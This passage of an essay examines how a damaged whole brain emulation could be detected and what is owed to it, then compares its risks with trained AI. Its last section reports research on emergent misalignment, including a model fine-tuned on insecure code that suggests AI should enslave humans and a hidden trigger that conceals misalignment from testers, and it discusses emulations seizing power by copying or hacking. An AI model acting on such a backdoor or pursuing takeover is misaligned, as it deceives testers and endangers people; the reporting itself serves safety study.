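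An emulation's actions may help staff notice a problem that it doesn't report. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that patients often deny their paralysis in words while acting as if they know about it. Similarly, an emulated woman might say that she felt fine and that music was as important to her as ever, but always find a reason not to play. The staff should take this avoidance seriously, even if she could explain it.

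### Asking her daughter

People who knew the teacher would notice things that no standard test covers. For example, a carer saw a man begin to cry at films after brain stimulation, a change that few questionnaires include. The daughter might notice within an hour that her mother had stopped interrupting people.

But a familiar manner doesn't prove that the rest of the mind is intact. If the builders had filled gaps by training, the emulation might be little more than a good imitation, like the diary model. The daughter would learn more by asking about something that nobody recorded, such as what they argued about on a particular holiday. A single wrong answer would mean little, because people often forget such details.

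The teacher's daughter would hardly be a neutral judge, because she might badly want the emulation to be her mother or find the whole idea repellent. The laboratory could mix letters that the teacher wrote while alive with letters from the emulation, remove anything that gave away the date, and ask the daughter to sort them. If she couldn't tell them apart, the emulation would at least write like her mother, but it could still be miserable. Carers of locked-in patients misjudge the patients' moods, and the daughter might do no better with the emulation's.

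### How long should they watch?

Some faults would show only now and then. Suppose a fault makes the teacher lose touch with reality for an hour, at random, once every 30 days of her own time on average. The chance that a test lasting a given number of days will include at least one episode is

chance = 1 − e^(−days/30)

where e is about 2.718. The table shows the result, along with how long each test would take in the laboratory if the emulation ran slower or faster than a living brain.

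| Length of test for the emulation | Chance of at least one episode | Time outside, 100 times slower | Time outside, 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 10 months | 4 minutes |
| 7 days | 21% | 1.9 years | 10 minutes |
| 30 days | 63% | 8.2 years | 43 minutes |
| 90 days | 95% | 25 years | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 138 days | 99% | 38 years | 3 hours 19 minutes |

A three-day test would miss this fault nine times out of ten. A 90-day test would usually catch it if the staff recognised every episode. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching it would fall to 78 per cent. A 90-day test would still miss a rarer fault, occurring once a year on average, about 78 per cent of the time.

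The first human emulation would probably run slowly, which would make long tests very hard to arrange. At a hundredth of a brain's speed, a 90-day test would take about 25 years, and no laboratory would wait that long. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain would finish the same test in an afternoon, but the isolation might make a healthy copy ill.

The laboratory could instead run 30 copies for three days each. Because the episodes come at random, the 30 copies together have the same 95 per cent chance of producing at least one episode as a single copy running for 90 days. But three-day tests miss faults that take longer to build up. If the teacher's emulation doesn't recover properly during sleep and breaks down after three weeks, a thousand such tests will find nothing, because each begins with a rested copy. They would also miss slow drift like that of the self-regulating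 neuron.

Resetting the emulation after each short test would hide the faults that take longest to develop. It would be better to save her state every few days and let her continue. If the staff noticed a problem on day 60, they could check the saved states to find out when it began.

If she can suffer, a longer test risks more suffering. An episode of terror on the second day would give the staff a reason to stop, but constant distress that nobody recognised would last for the whole test. She would then suffer 30 times as much in a 90-day test as in a three-day one, and running the test faster would not make it any shorter for her. Dividing the 90 days among 30 copies would limit each copy to three days of distress, but the total would be the same.

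### A copy that cannot answer

An emulation might also understand everything and be unable to respond. Some patients are in a similar state after severe brain injuries. In 2006, researchers asked a young woman to imagine playing tennis. She seemed awake but unaware, yet her brain activity on functional MRI resembled that of healthy volunteers. Another patient later answered yes-or-no questions about their life by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that experts prefer the term "covert awareness" for this condition.

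Schnakers and colleagues cite analyses that found covert awareness in 14 to 17 per cent of patients diagnosed as awake but unaware, and a more recent study across several hospitals that found it in as many as 25 per cent. They also say that doctors who don't use sensitive tests misdiagnose nearly 40 per cent of patients with severe brain injuries.

The tests for covert awareness miss some people. Hawkins describes a patient who showed no response during one test but later recovered enough to say she had understood the task and tried to do it. A researcher at Columbia University Irving Medical Center warns that the tests may also miss patients whose injuries affect their understanding of speech. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* points out that a person can fail to follow a command because of a problem at any step between hearing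 it and moving. An emulation would have a few extra steps that could fail, such as the link between its motor cortex and its simulated muscles.

The tests can also indicate awareness where there is no evidence for it. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) applied ten published methods of analysing EEG to recordings from patients who had received no command from the researchers, so any sign of following a command was false. Seven methods gave a positive result in no more than 7 per cent of patients, but the other three did so in 14, 22 and 23 per cent. With one of those three, allowing seven attempts instead of one raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14 to 63 per cent.

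The team had to rebuild most of the methods from their published descriptions, and a second attempt at rebuilding two of them gave quite different results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the reported cases of covert awareness are still probably false, but they can't all be, because patients with positive results recover better on average. In one group of unresponsive patients that Hawkins cites, those with signs of covert awareness were more than four times as likely as the others to be functionally independent a year after their injury.

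Gorenshtein and colleagues also corrected the statistics of one method and tested it on new patients. The share with a false positive fell from 23 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The corrected method still detected a difference between imagining a movement and resting in 93 per cent of sessions with stroke patients.

Testing an emulation for covert awareness should be easier in several ways. While the teacher was alive, the staff could record her brain activity as she imagined playing a scale, then later look for the same pattern in a silent copy. They could give the copy the same instruction hundreds of times, restoring the same saved state each time so that she never got tired. They could also run the analysis just as many times without the instruction to measure false alarms. A clear response would be strong evidence that she had understood, but a lack of response would leave the staff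 unsure, because the fault that silenced her might also have damaged her hearing or her ability to imagine music.

### Watching every neuron

Doctors can only observe a patient's brain from outside the skull or at a few points inside it. A laboratory running an emulation could see every spike and the state of every receptor and chemical in the model. Engineers could also replay a period of apparent distress as often as they liked, or change a single synapse to see the effect.

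This would make some faults easy to find. A seizure would be obvious at once, and anyone who plotted the drifting neuron's conductances would have seen the problem well before its firing changed. The staff could also compare the teacher's brain with its state a month earlier without needing a theory of how it works.

To know whether she was unhappy, however, they would have to know what unhappiness looks like in her neurons. Linssen and Koene say that researchers can't yet decode the meaning of spikes in general, so a test based on spikes may be hard to interpret. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting any measurement of it, and that even a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines. Koene (2025) says in *From Structure to Self* that the right measures of success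 depend on what one assumes a mind is.

Without a theory, the laboratory could still ask the teacher several times a day how she felt, and train a program to predict her answers from her brain activity. The program might then estimate her mood when she was asleep or too upset to talk. But because it learned from her reports, it would be least reliable when they were wrong. If she was in despair and sincerely denied it, the program would learn to label despair as contentment.

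Experiments could provide some independent evidence. If staff reduced a pattern of activity they suspected of causing distress, and an emulated teacher then went back to the piano after weeks of avoiding it, they would have good reason to think the pattern had contributed to the distress. This test wouldn't work on a copy that couldn't speak or move, because it would have no behaviour to change.

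## What would be owed to a damaged emulation, and should the first one be made?

Suppose the staff are convinced that the music teacher's emulation is terrified almost all the time, and nobody can find the cause. They could keep her running, pause her, try to repair her or delete her. The right choice depends partly on whether she can suffer, which they can't know for sure.

### Treating the copy like the original

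Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* addresses this uncertainty by comparing an emulation to the original. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original" and to treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real one. Sandberg told Live Science that there would be no easy way to prove whether software can suffer, so it is safer to assume that it can. A laboratory that follows this advice may take unnecessary care with a program, but one that wrongly assumes emulations cannot suffer may torture someone.

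Evidence from an emulation's electrical activity can overturn the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that if this activity looked unlike the real animal's, the simulation was probably not close at all. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest no consciousness, though he thought that case came closer to being worrying.

This exception could be dangerous for damaged emulations. Damage makes a copy's activity differ from the original's, so a badly damaged copy might lose its protection because of the damage. People with anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis have disordered brains too, and they plainly suffer. It would be safer to withdraw protection only when the copy's activity is a kind associated with unconsciousness in living patients.

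Sandberg expects researchers to emulate animals before humans. Laboratories can already do almost anything to worms and insects, so his principle would require little of researchers until they emulated mammals. For mammals he suggests virtual painkillers, which would simply leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This requires knowing which signals those are, and Ars Technica points out that pain isn't an animal's only source of suffering. Blocking pain wouldn't stop the teacher's terror, and nobody knows which signals to leave out to prevent it.

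Sandberg argues that it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human emulation if it would be wrong to do so to a person in the same condition. He recognizes that laboratories might then end up with many emulation "patients" who needed significant resources, taught researchers nothing and had no realistic chance of a cure. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also said that some emulations might have rights and yet "have existences not worth experiencing".

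The analogy with patients is less strict than it sounds, because doctors in many countries may withdraw life support when a patient has refused it or no longer benefits from it. Medical ethics also has no settled rule that would apply to pausing an emulation for thirty years, because nobody can do that to a patient.

### Run, pause, repair or delete

Sandberg told Live Science that he was uncertain whether researchers could store damaged emulations while they tried to make better versions. The case for storage is that the teacher would feel nothing while stored. If somebody found a cure in thirty years, she would go straight from terror to relief, although her daughter would be thirty years older or dead. If nobody ever restarted her, for her it would be the same as deletion, but nobody would have had to take responsibility for deleting her.

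Somebody might also restart her without a cure. Suppose storage gives her a 20 per cent chance of a cure followed by 30 good years, and a 5 per cent chance that a thief or a careless new owner runs her for a year while she is still ill. On average, she gets six good years and 0.05 years of terror. Storage is then the better choice unless a year of terror is more than 120 times as bad as a good year is good. But if the thief runs her at 1,000 times human speed, she experiences a thousand years of terror in that one year, and the average rises to 50. These figures are invented, but they show how much the case for storage depends on keeping the file secure.

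Pausing her quickly still makes sense, because it stops the terror and leaves every other option open. The staff can then take months to decide what to do without her suffering in the meantime. Since she can't speak for herself while paused, she should choose a guardian before the scan. These reasons wouldn't justify pausing an emulation that was merely strange. If the teacher had lost interest in music but was enjoying her life, pausing her against her will would take that life away.

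Repair raises a problem of consent. Gizmodo's article lists rights for human-like emulations, including rights not to be experimented on and not to have their code changed against their will. There are no tested treatments for emulations, so any repair would be an experiment. If the staff tried ten settings on ten copies and one worked, the other nine copies would have been frightened for nothing. Trying all ten on a single copy, restoring her saved state between trials, would cause just as much fear.

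Engineers who found the fault in the model could correct it and start again from the scan. The new copy would remember nothing since the scan, which might be a mercy if the damaged copy had spent three days in terror, but not if she had formed friendships over three years. Sandberg calls this kind of loss a partial death. Starting again might also not help the copy who suffered, but only replace her with a healthier one.

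The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would be as revolting as murder, but that deleting one of several seems "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore it from a backup. This argument is too hasty, because a backup doesn't contain what the deleted copy has lived through since the backup, and if the copy was ill from the start, the backup has the same illness.

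Deletion has one advantage over storage, which is that nobody can ever restart her. The best reason to delete her would be that she asked for it. But a terrified person's wish to die may be a symptom, and if the teacher were later cured, she might be glad that the staff had refused. The staff could instead pause her at once and agree to delete the file if nobody found a cure within a period she had chosen in advance.

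### The case for not making one

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should have to face these choices yet. Gizmodo quotes him comparing the first conscious machines to infants that scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He says that no ethics committee in a democracy would approve such a project, and that the machines would have no one on the committee to represent them. The comparison suits early emulations especially well because their builders would be trying to give them human feelings without knowing how to avoid the deficits.

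In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines could add a great deal, perhaps irreversibly, because they might one day far outnumber humans. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering. He concludes that it is wrong to take such a large and uncertain risk, and that anyone who wants to prevent the suffering should support research to reduce this ignorance.

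The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on showing that emulations would suffer. But it is mainly about an "explosion" of suffering across huge numbers of minds. If one teacher has a frightening afternoon and is then paused, that is not suffering on such a scale, though her file would be easy to copy. Metzinger also allows exceptions for very good reasons, and saving a dying person's life might be one.

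He says that suffering requires four conditions, including consciousness and a conscious model of oneself, and that blocking any one would prevent it. Engineers designing a new kind of AI might be able to leave out the self-model. But builders of an emulation would first have to find the self-model among billions of copied neurons, and removing it would defeat the purpose, since the teacher wanted to survive as herself.

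Sandberg and Metzinger disagree most about how to learn more about artificial suffering. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone won't settle whether software can suffer. "We have to build these systems", he said, and ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Metzinger warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it. If both are right, some emulation must be the first to be asked, and its builders will know less about how to help it than later builders will.

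Other philosophers make weaker or more conditional cases. Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, argues only that such research might wrong its subjects, depending on how researchers create and treat them. Beckers (2018), in *AAAI*, discusses the concerns that AI might cause humans extreme suffering and that humans might cause an AI extreme suffering, which some people take seriously even if the chance is very small. He argues that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind these concerns must support a ban on conscious AI, though he finds those assumptions problematic.

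In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear, a rule that an early emulation would break almost by definition. They also argue that people who create a mind probably owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. If so, a laboratory would have a duty to care for its damaged emulations.

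### Would better institutions be enough?

Chomanski thinks much depends on who will have power over emulations. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on condition that Balthasar holds a remote control that can change the child's moods or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone reliably did what was just, but should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so the answer depends on whether institutions give them an incentive to treat the child well.

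Chomanski doubts that familiar institutions would protect emulations. People who wanted licences to make emulations might capture the licensing body. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's well-being, and there is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. Sandberg proposes giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, but Chomanski replies that the people enforcing those laws would be no more trustworthy than the scientists.

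He prefers competition. Emulations could earn money, pay private agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if they were served badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

This is an interesting answer to abuse, but it doesn't address damage. Chomanski explicitly assumes that people have found ways to limit artificial suffering and to know when it occurs, while Metzinger's case depends on their not having found them. The teacher's emulation might also be too ill to earn a wage or judge an agency, and if she were the only emulation in the world, no agencies would be competing for her.

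Chomanski admits that his plan probably wouldn't work for emulated animals, because they can't make contracts. For them he suggests letting outsiders sue over mistreatment and keep part of the damages. Such lawsuits might help a damaged human more than the competing agencies would. But outsiders who profit from finding victims also have a reason to want them, so he proposes that the builders' liability insurers could help control the abuse. An insurer that had to pay for decades of care would at least want to know the failure rate before anyone switched on the first copy.

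### Can the teacher agree on her copy's behalf?

The teacher consented to the scan while she was alive. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be legally bound by a contract it had no part in signing. If the emulation is a different person, it seems clear that she couldn't sign for it. If it is the same person, she did sign, but patients who agree to join medical research can normally withdraw at any time. On either view, her signature can't oblige the copy to remain a test subject.

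The question could arise even if the original person was enthusiastic about emulation, though some people expect that it never will. One respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, argued that a faithful emulation of such a person would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. But nobody would know whether an early emulation was faithful, and even a perfect copy could change its mind, because people are often enthusiastic about things they have never tried.

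Chomanski notes that an emulation can't agree to its own creation, but neither can a baby, so lack of consent is not enough to make creating it wrong. A more useful test, from Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, is that people should generally not create someone if they expect that person's life not to be worth living. A 90 per cent chance of lasting terror would surely fail this test, though a 90 per cent chance of a poor memory for names might pass.

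Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. That objection is weaker when the volunteer would soon die anyway and so has much less to lose. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) describes a person who watched dementia shrink their mother's brain and now faces the same disease. Besides ordinary euthanasia or letting the illness take its course, doctors offer to end the patient's life by pumping a preservative through the blood vessels of the brain, and then to keep the brain in cold storage.

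The volunteer's illness makes no difference to the copy, which would be just as frightened if its original had forty years to live instead of a month. The illness also doesn't make emulation urgent. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, argues that preservation should count as a life-saving measure and says that a chemically preserved brain could last for millennia. If he is right, the teacher needs to be preserved now but can be emulated later.

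Waiting would also leave her brain intact, so a later team could measure whatever today's scans miss. But the organisation storing her brain might fail, and she would probably never see her daughter again. Even so, the strongest argument for hurrying, that a person's life is at stake, is a reason to preserve the brain rather than to switch on a copy.

### Nine damaged copies for one healthy one

Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a healthy mind, whatever happened in earlier attempts. If p is the chance of success, the average number of damaged copies before the first healthy one is

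damaged copies = (1 − p) / p

which is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of damaged copies first | Chance of ten or more damaged copies first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 90% |
| 10% | 9 | 35% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | Practically none |

Nine failures is an average. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the laboratory has one chance in ten of succeeding on the first attempt, and about the same chance of failing at least 22 times before it succeeds.

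The laboratory would probably learn from its failures. If each one raised the next attempt's chance of success by ten percentage points, the average number of failures before the first success would fall from nine to 2.7. But the 10 per cent chance of success might instead mean that the method has one chance in ten of working at all. A formula that is wrong for every synapse, for example, would spoil every copy. In that case, one clear failure would make a second attempt with the same method almost pointless, and a team that kept using it would go on making damaged minds indefinitely.

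How long the staff take to notice that a copy is disturbed also matters. If they take 90 days each time, the nine copies will spend a combined total of more than two years disturbed.

The source of the fault also matters. If it is an error in the model, researchers can correct it and reuse the same scan, so all nine damaged copies might be of the teacher. If the scans are bad, every attempt needs another volunteer, and nine people will have given up their brains for nothing. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", Sandberg says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

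The nine copies who lived through the bad episodes would get nothing in return, and the healthy copy would remember none of those episodes. This differs from a course of treatment, in which one patient goes through nine bad episodes to get her life back, though people who think that all the copies are the teacher might compare the two. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses how much moral weight several emulations of one brain should have. However much weight their continued existence should have, nine frightened copies seem to be nine frightened minds, because having a double makes none of them less afraid.

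Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, mentions cloning as an earlier field with comparable dilemmas. Ian Wilmut's team fused 277 eggs with cells from an adult ewe and transferred 29 embryos to produce one lamb, Dolly, born in 1996. Many cloned animals of other species died before or soon after birth, or had serious abnormalities. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academies recommended a legal ban on human reproductive cloning because it was dangerous and likely to fail, but called for a review of the scientific evidence within five years.

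Most of Dolly's failed predecessors were eggs and early embryos that could not have felt anything, so the figure of one success in 277 attempts overstates the suffering. The objection to cloning humans rested more on the pregnancies that failed late and the newborns that were ill. A damaged emulation would be worse off than an ill newborn in one way, since it could have an adult's memories and fears from its first moment. But staff could pause an emulation within seconds, which they can't do for a sick baby.

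At a 10 per cent success rate, the first human emulation shouldn't be made. The teacher's preserved brain can stay in storage until the odds improve, and the damaged copies would suffer most of the harm from going ahead now.

### Which precautions would work without better understanding?

Practising on animals would improve the odds, and it needs no theory of the mind. A laboratory that produced 29 healthy emulated mice in a row could be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate for mice was below 10 per cent. It would need 299 to be as confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Some disturbances of mood would appear in mice, since mice given antibodies against NMDA receptors lost interest in pleasant things, but a delusion about being dead would not. Researchers would need much of the understanding they lack to know how far a good record with mice applies to people. Under Sandberg's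 principle, they would also owe care to the failed mice.

Running the first emulation slowly is easier. If the staff take an hour to notice distress and respond, an emulation at normal speed suffers for an hour, but one running 100 times slower experiences only 36 seconds of distress. Pausing a normal-speed copy after every simulated minute to inspect the results would work about as well. Neither method requires knowing how the brain works, provided the distress is recognisable. They do little about faults that take weeks to appear, because the emulation still has to live through those weeks.

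Starting the emulation under sedation might not spare it suffering. Metzinger points out that people under anaesthesia don't suffer, and a sedated copy could still reveal a seizure. But a simulated drug acts on simulated receptors, which the laboratory may have modelled incorrectly, so the dose might leave the teacher unable to move but fully awake. The staff couldn't rule this out, because there is no reliable test for consciousness in an emulation. Sedation would also hide most of what they wanted to learn, since terror and delusions appear when a mind is awake.

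Stopping rules are easy to adopt and require less knowledge, but somebody has to write them before the first run, because a team that has worked for years will be tempted to give a struggling copy one more day. The rules could require a pause after any seizure, at the teacher's request, or at the end of an agreed period, and give the decision to someone outside the laboratory. The team could also ask her every day whether she wanted to continue, and pause her unless she clearly said yes. This daily question would do more than a stop button to protect a copy who couldn't speak, but it wouldn't protect one who sincerely denied that anything was wrong.

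The programme also needs a limit on failures. If it had to end after three damaged copies, a method with a 10 per cent success rate would still have a 27 per cent chance of producing a healthy one, and no more than three people would be harmed. Without such a rule, researchers would treat each failure as a reason to try again, so that the earlier ones had not been for nothing.

Waiting for better theory is the only one of these precautions that would supply the missing understanding, and Metzinger's ban is one way to enforce the wait. Chomanski objects that an outright ban would give up the possible benefits and could leave the work to unscrupulous people in a black market. This objection is weaker against a pause only on attempts to emulate humans, because preservation and most animal work could continue. Researchers could also learn about distress from people who can describe it, such as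 volunteers who take ketamine or patients with electrodes in their brains. That would be slower than building an emulation and asking it, but it wouldn't create any new minds.

A date such as 2050 is a rather arbitrary time to stop waiting, and Metzinger himself would change it in response to evidence. It would be better to wait until researchers can examine a hundred emulated mice before switching them on and correctly predict which ones will be unwell. They could then make the same prediction about the teacher's emulation before running it.

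## Are the risks greater or smaller than those of poorly understood AI?

AI developers can't inspect a newly trained model and predict how it will behave, either. They adjust billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Then they test it, much as the teacher's laboratory would have to switch on her copy and watch. Some people who worry about such AI have proposed emulation as a safer route to a powerful digital mind. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives the simplest reason, that an emulation might share human values just because it is based on a human brain.

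An early emulation is probably less dangerous to the public than a powerful AI model that nobody understands, but it is much more likely to be harmed itself.

### A known kind of mind

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) She gives a fuller argument, developed with Carl Shulman, in a talk called *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*.

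Animals differ greatly in what they want, and Salamon thinks the range of goals an AI could have is even wider. With most of those goals, a powerful AI would rearrange the world in ways that killed us. Emulations would be "a relatively known quantity" because they would start with human values. Psychologists also know a good deal about people, so society could choose suitable candidates for scanning and design safeguards before the technology arrived.

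Her other main argument is that fast emulations would have more time to work out how to build AI safely. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for this work. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan to upload humans before 2040, applies the same idea to AI safety researchers, who could run faster once uploaded. The organiser suggests that an upload might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

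80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, adds that people have long experience understanding human minds, which might make an emulation's behaviour easier to interpret and correct. It also expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as the roundworm long before humans, which would give society some warning. It supports research on how to govern emulations but isn't sure that speeding up the technology would be good overall.

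At a Carboncopies workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Koene raised the possibility that emulation might let people keep up with AI by giving them some of its speed and capacity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, doubted this, saying that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars.

### What if the copy is damaged?

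Salamon defines an emulation as a copy so exact that it has the original's behaviour, goals and voice, but an early emulation might have the original's voice without its goals. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation), Bostrom wrote that a perfect emulation process could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but that a cruder one would probably come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

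This matters for safety because an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do useful work, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Values can change while most abilities stay intact, as happened to the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble while taking dopamine agonists. A company that tested an emulation only on its work could easily miss a change like that.

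Tallinn told Koene that there could be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and that losing some humanity might bring advantages. For example, an emulation that had stopped caring about its family would have more time for work. Employers who copied their most productive emulations would then make this damage more common.

Some plans for emulation also leave out details that motives may depend on. One participant in the discussion of the 2040 plan explains a standard argument for ignoring much of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, and chemicals can't diffuse far in that time. On this view, everything that matters for thinking must happen in the membranes and synapses, so a scan can ignore processes such as gene regulation.

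That argument is reasonable for recognising a face or answering a question, but much weaker for mood, attachment and appetite, which change over hours or months. (Another participant objected that even in fast thinking, support cells called glia may influence how neurons signal.) A laboratory that followed the argument might copy the teacher's quick wit accurately but get wrong her affection for her daughter, which Salamon's case depends on.

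The "known quantity" argument is still fairly good for a copy with a few faults of a kind that patients also have. A compulsive gambler wants something other people can recognise, and psychiatrists have seen many compulsive gamblers. If the teacher's emulation had one badly set receptor and was otherwise accurate, doctors would have some idea of what to expect from her. The argument is poor for a copy that is partly guesswork. If the builders had filled large gaps by training, her mind might drift away from anything human, and doctors would have much less idea of what to expect.

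The 4,000 years of extra research also look less attractive if emulations can become ill. If each one had a 1 per cent chance per subjective year of developing a lasting disturbance, about 37 per cent would still be well after a century, and practically none after 4,000 years. Restarting them from saved states would only partly help, because research that takes thousands of years builds on earlier work. They could leave notes for their restarted selves, as scientists already do for their successors, but this would give up some of the advantage of having minds that don't die.

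### Bostrom's doubts and Russell's refusal

Bostrom gives three main reasons in *Superintelligence* why emulation might not be the safer route. One is that an emulation that improves itself may become less predictable than an AI designed carefully from the start. Salamon accepts a similar point, saying that once people start editing brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast".

Emulations might also lack some human motives, or inherit the darker ones. Even a perfect copy could have the second problem, because humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours says. Choosing the right person to scan would help, but nobody has tested how a kind person would behave if she had a thousand copies of herself and ran a thousand times faster.

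Bostrom's third reason is that society would have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more powerful AI. Salamon agrees that emulation is not a stable state, since emulated researchers could build such AI faster than living ones. She still thinks emulation would probably improve the odds.

Suppose going straight to advanced AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the transition to emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. That seems possible if careful, sane emulations do the research. But if damaged or unstable emulations raised the risk of the first transition to 25 per cent, they would have to cut the later risk to below 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the mental health of the first emulations could determine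 whether Salamon is right.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects emulation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He groups it with evolving programs by simulated natural selection, as methods that "guarantee we won't understand how they work", and calls such proposals so obviously bad that he won't discuss them further. Hanson, who thinks Russell is obsessed with absolute control, quotes this passage in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, and replies that he has written a whole book on why emulations are not obviously a bad idea.

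Russell's objection is a good one, but it also counts against today's leading AI models, because their developers don't fully understand how they work. It is a reason to prefer AI designed to be understood, which would be safer than either those models or brain emulations.

People also live safely among other people whose brains they don't understand, but this is partly because nobody can think a thousand times faster than everyone else or make copies of himself. An emulation might do both. At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene raised the possibility that a single bad actor could become all-powerful once uploaded. Salamon expects that copies of one emulation could take over through economic competition or hacking.

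Mental instability would make an emulation more dangerous. If a man controlling a bank has a manic episode, his colleagues usually have days to notice and take away his access. If he were an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a week-long episode would be over in about ten minutes. By then, he could have made thousands of bad decisions, and any copies he made during the episode would start out manic.

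The first human emulation is unlikely to have this kind of power, though. It would probably run slowly on an enormous computer, and a single confused person thinking at a hundredth of normal speed would pose little threat. The danger would come later, if a company copied a mind with undetected faults and gave the copies faster hardware and important work.

### How trained AI models go wrong

Trained AI models are already in wide use, so researchers can study their failures directly. The clearest example of a small change with wide effects is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. (A misaligned AI is one whose goals or conduct conflict with what people want from it.)

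Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said that he was bored. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time.

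In one control experiment, they trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The change apparently depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when the user's message contained a particular marker. It gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time with the marker, compared with less than 0.1 per cent without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have thought the model was safe.

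Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other kinds of bad material, such as harmful medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment by comparing a model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found several patterns associated with misaligned characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved its answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore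 normal behaviour.

A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without new training. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three language models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, so the researchers could measure how far a model had moved from that role at any point.

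Models stayed close to the assistant role in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The further they drifted, the more likely they were to give harmful or bizarre replies. In tests where users tried to push the models into bad characters, keeping the relevant activity within its normal range cut harmful replies by roughly half without making the models noticeably less capable.

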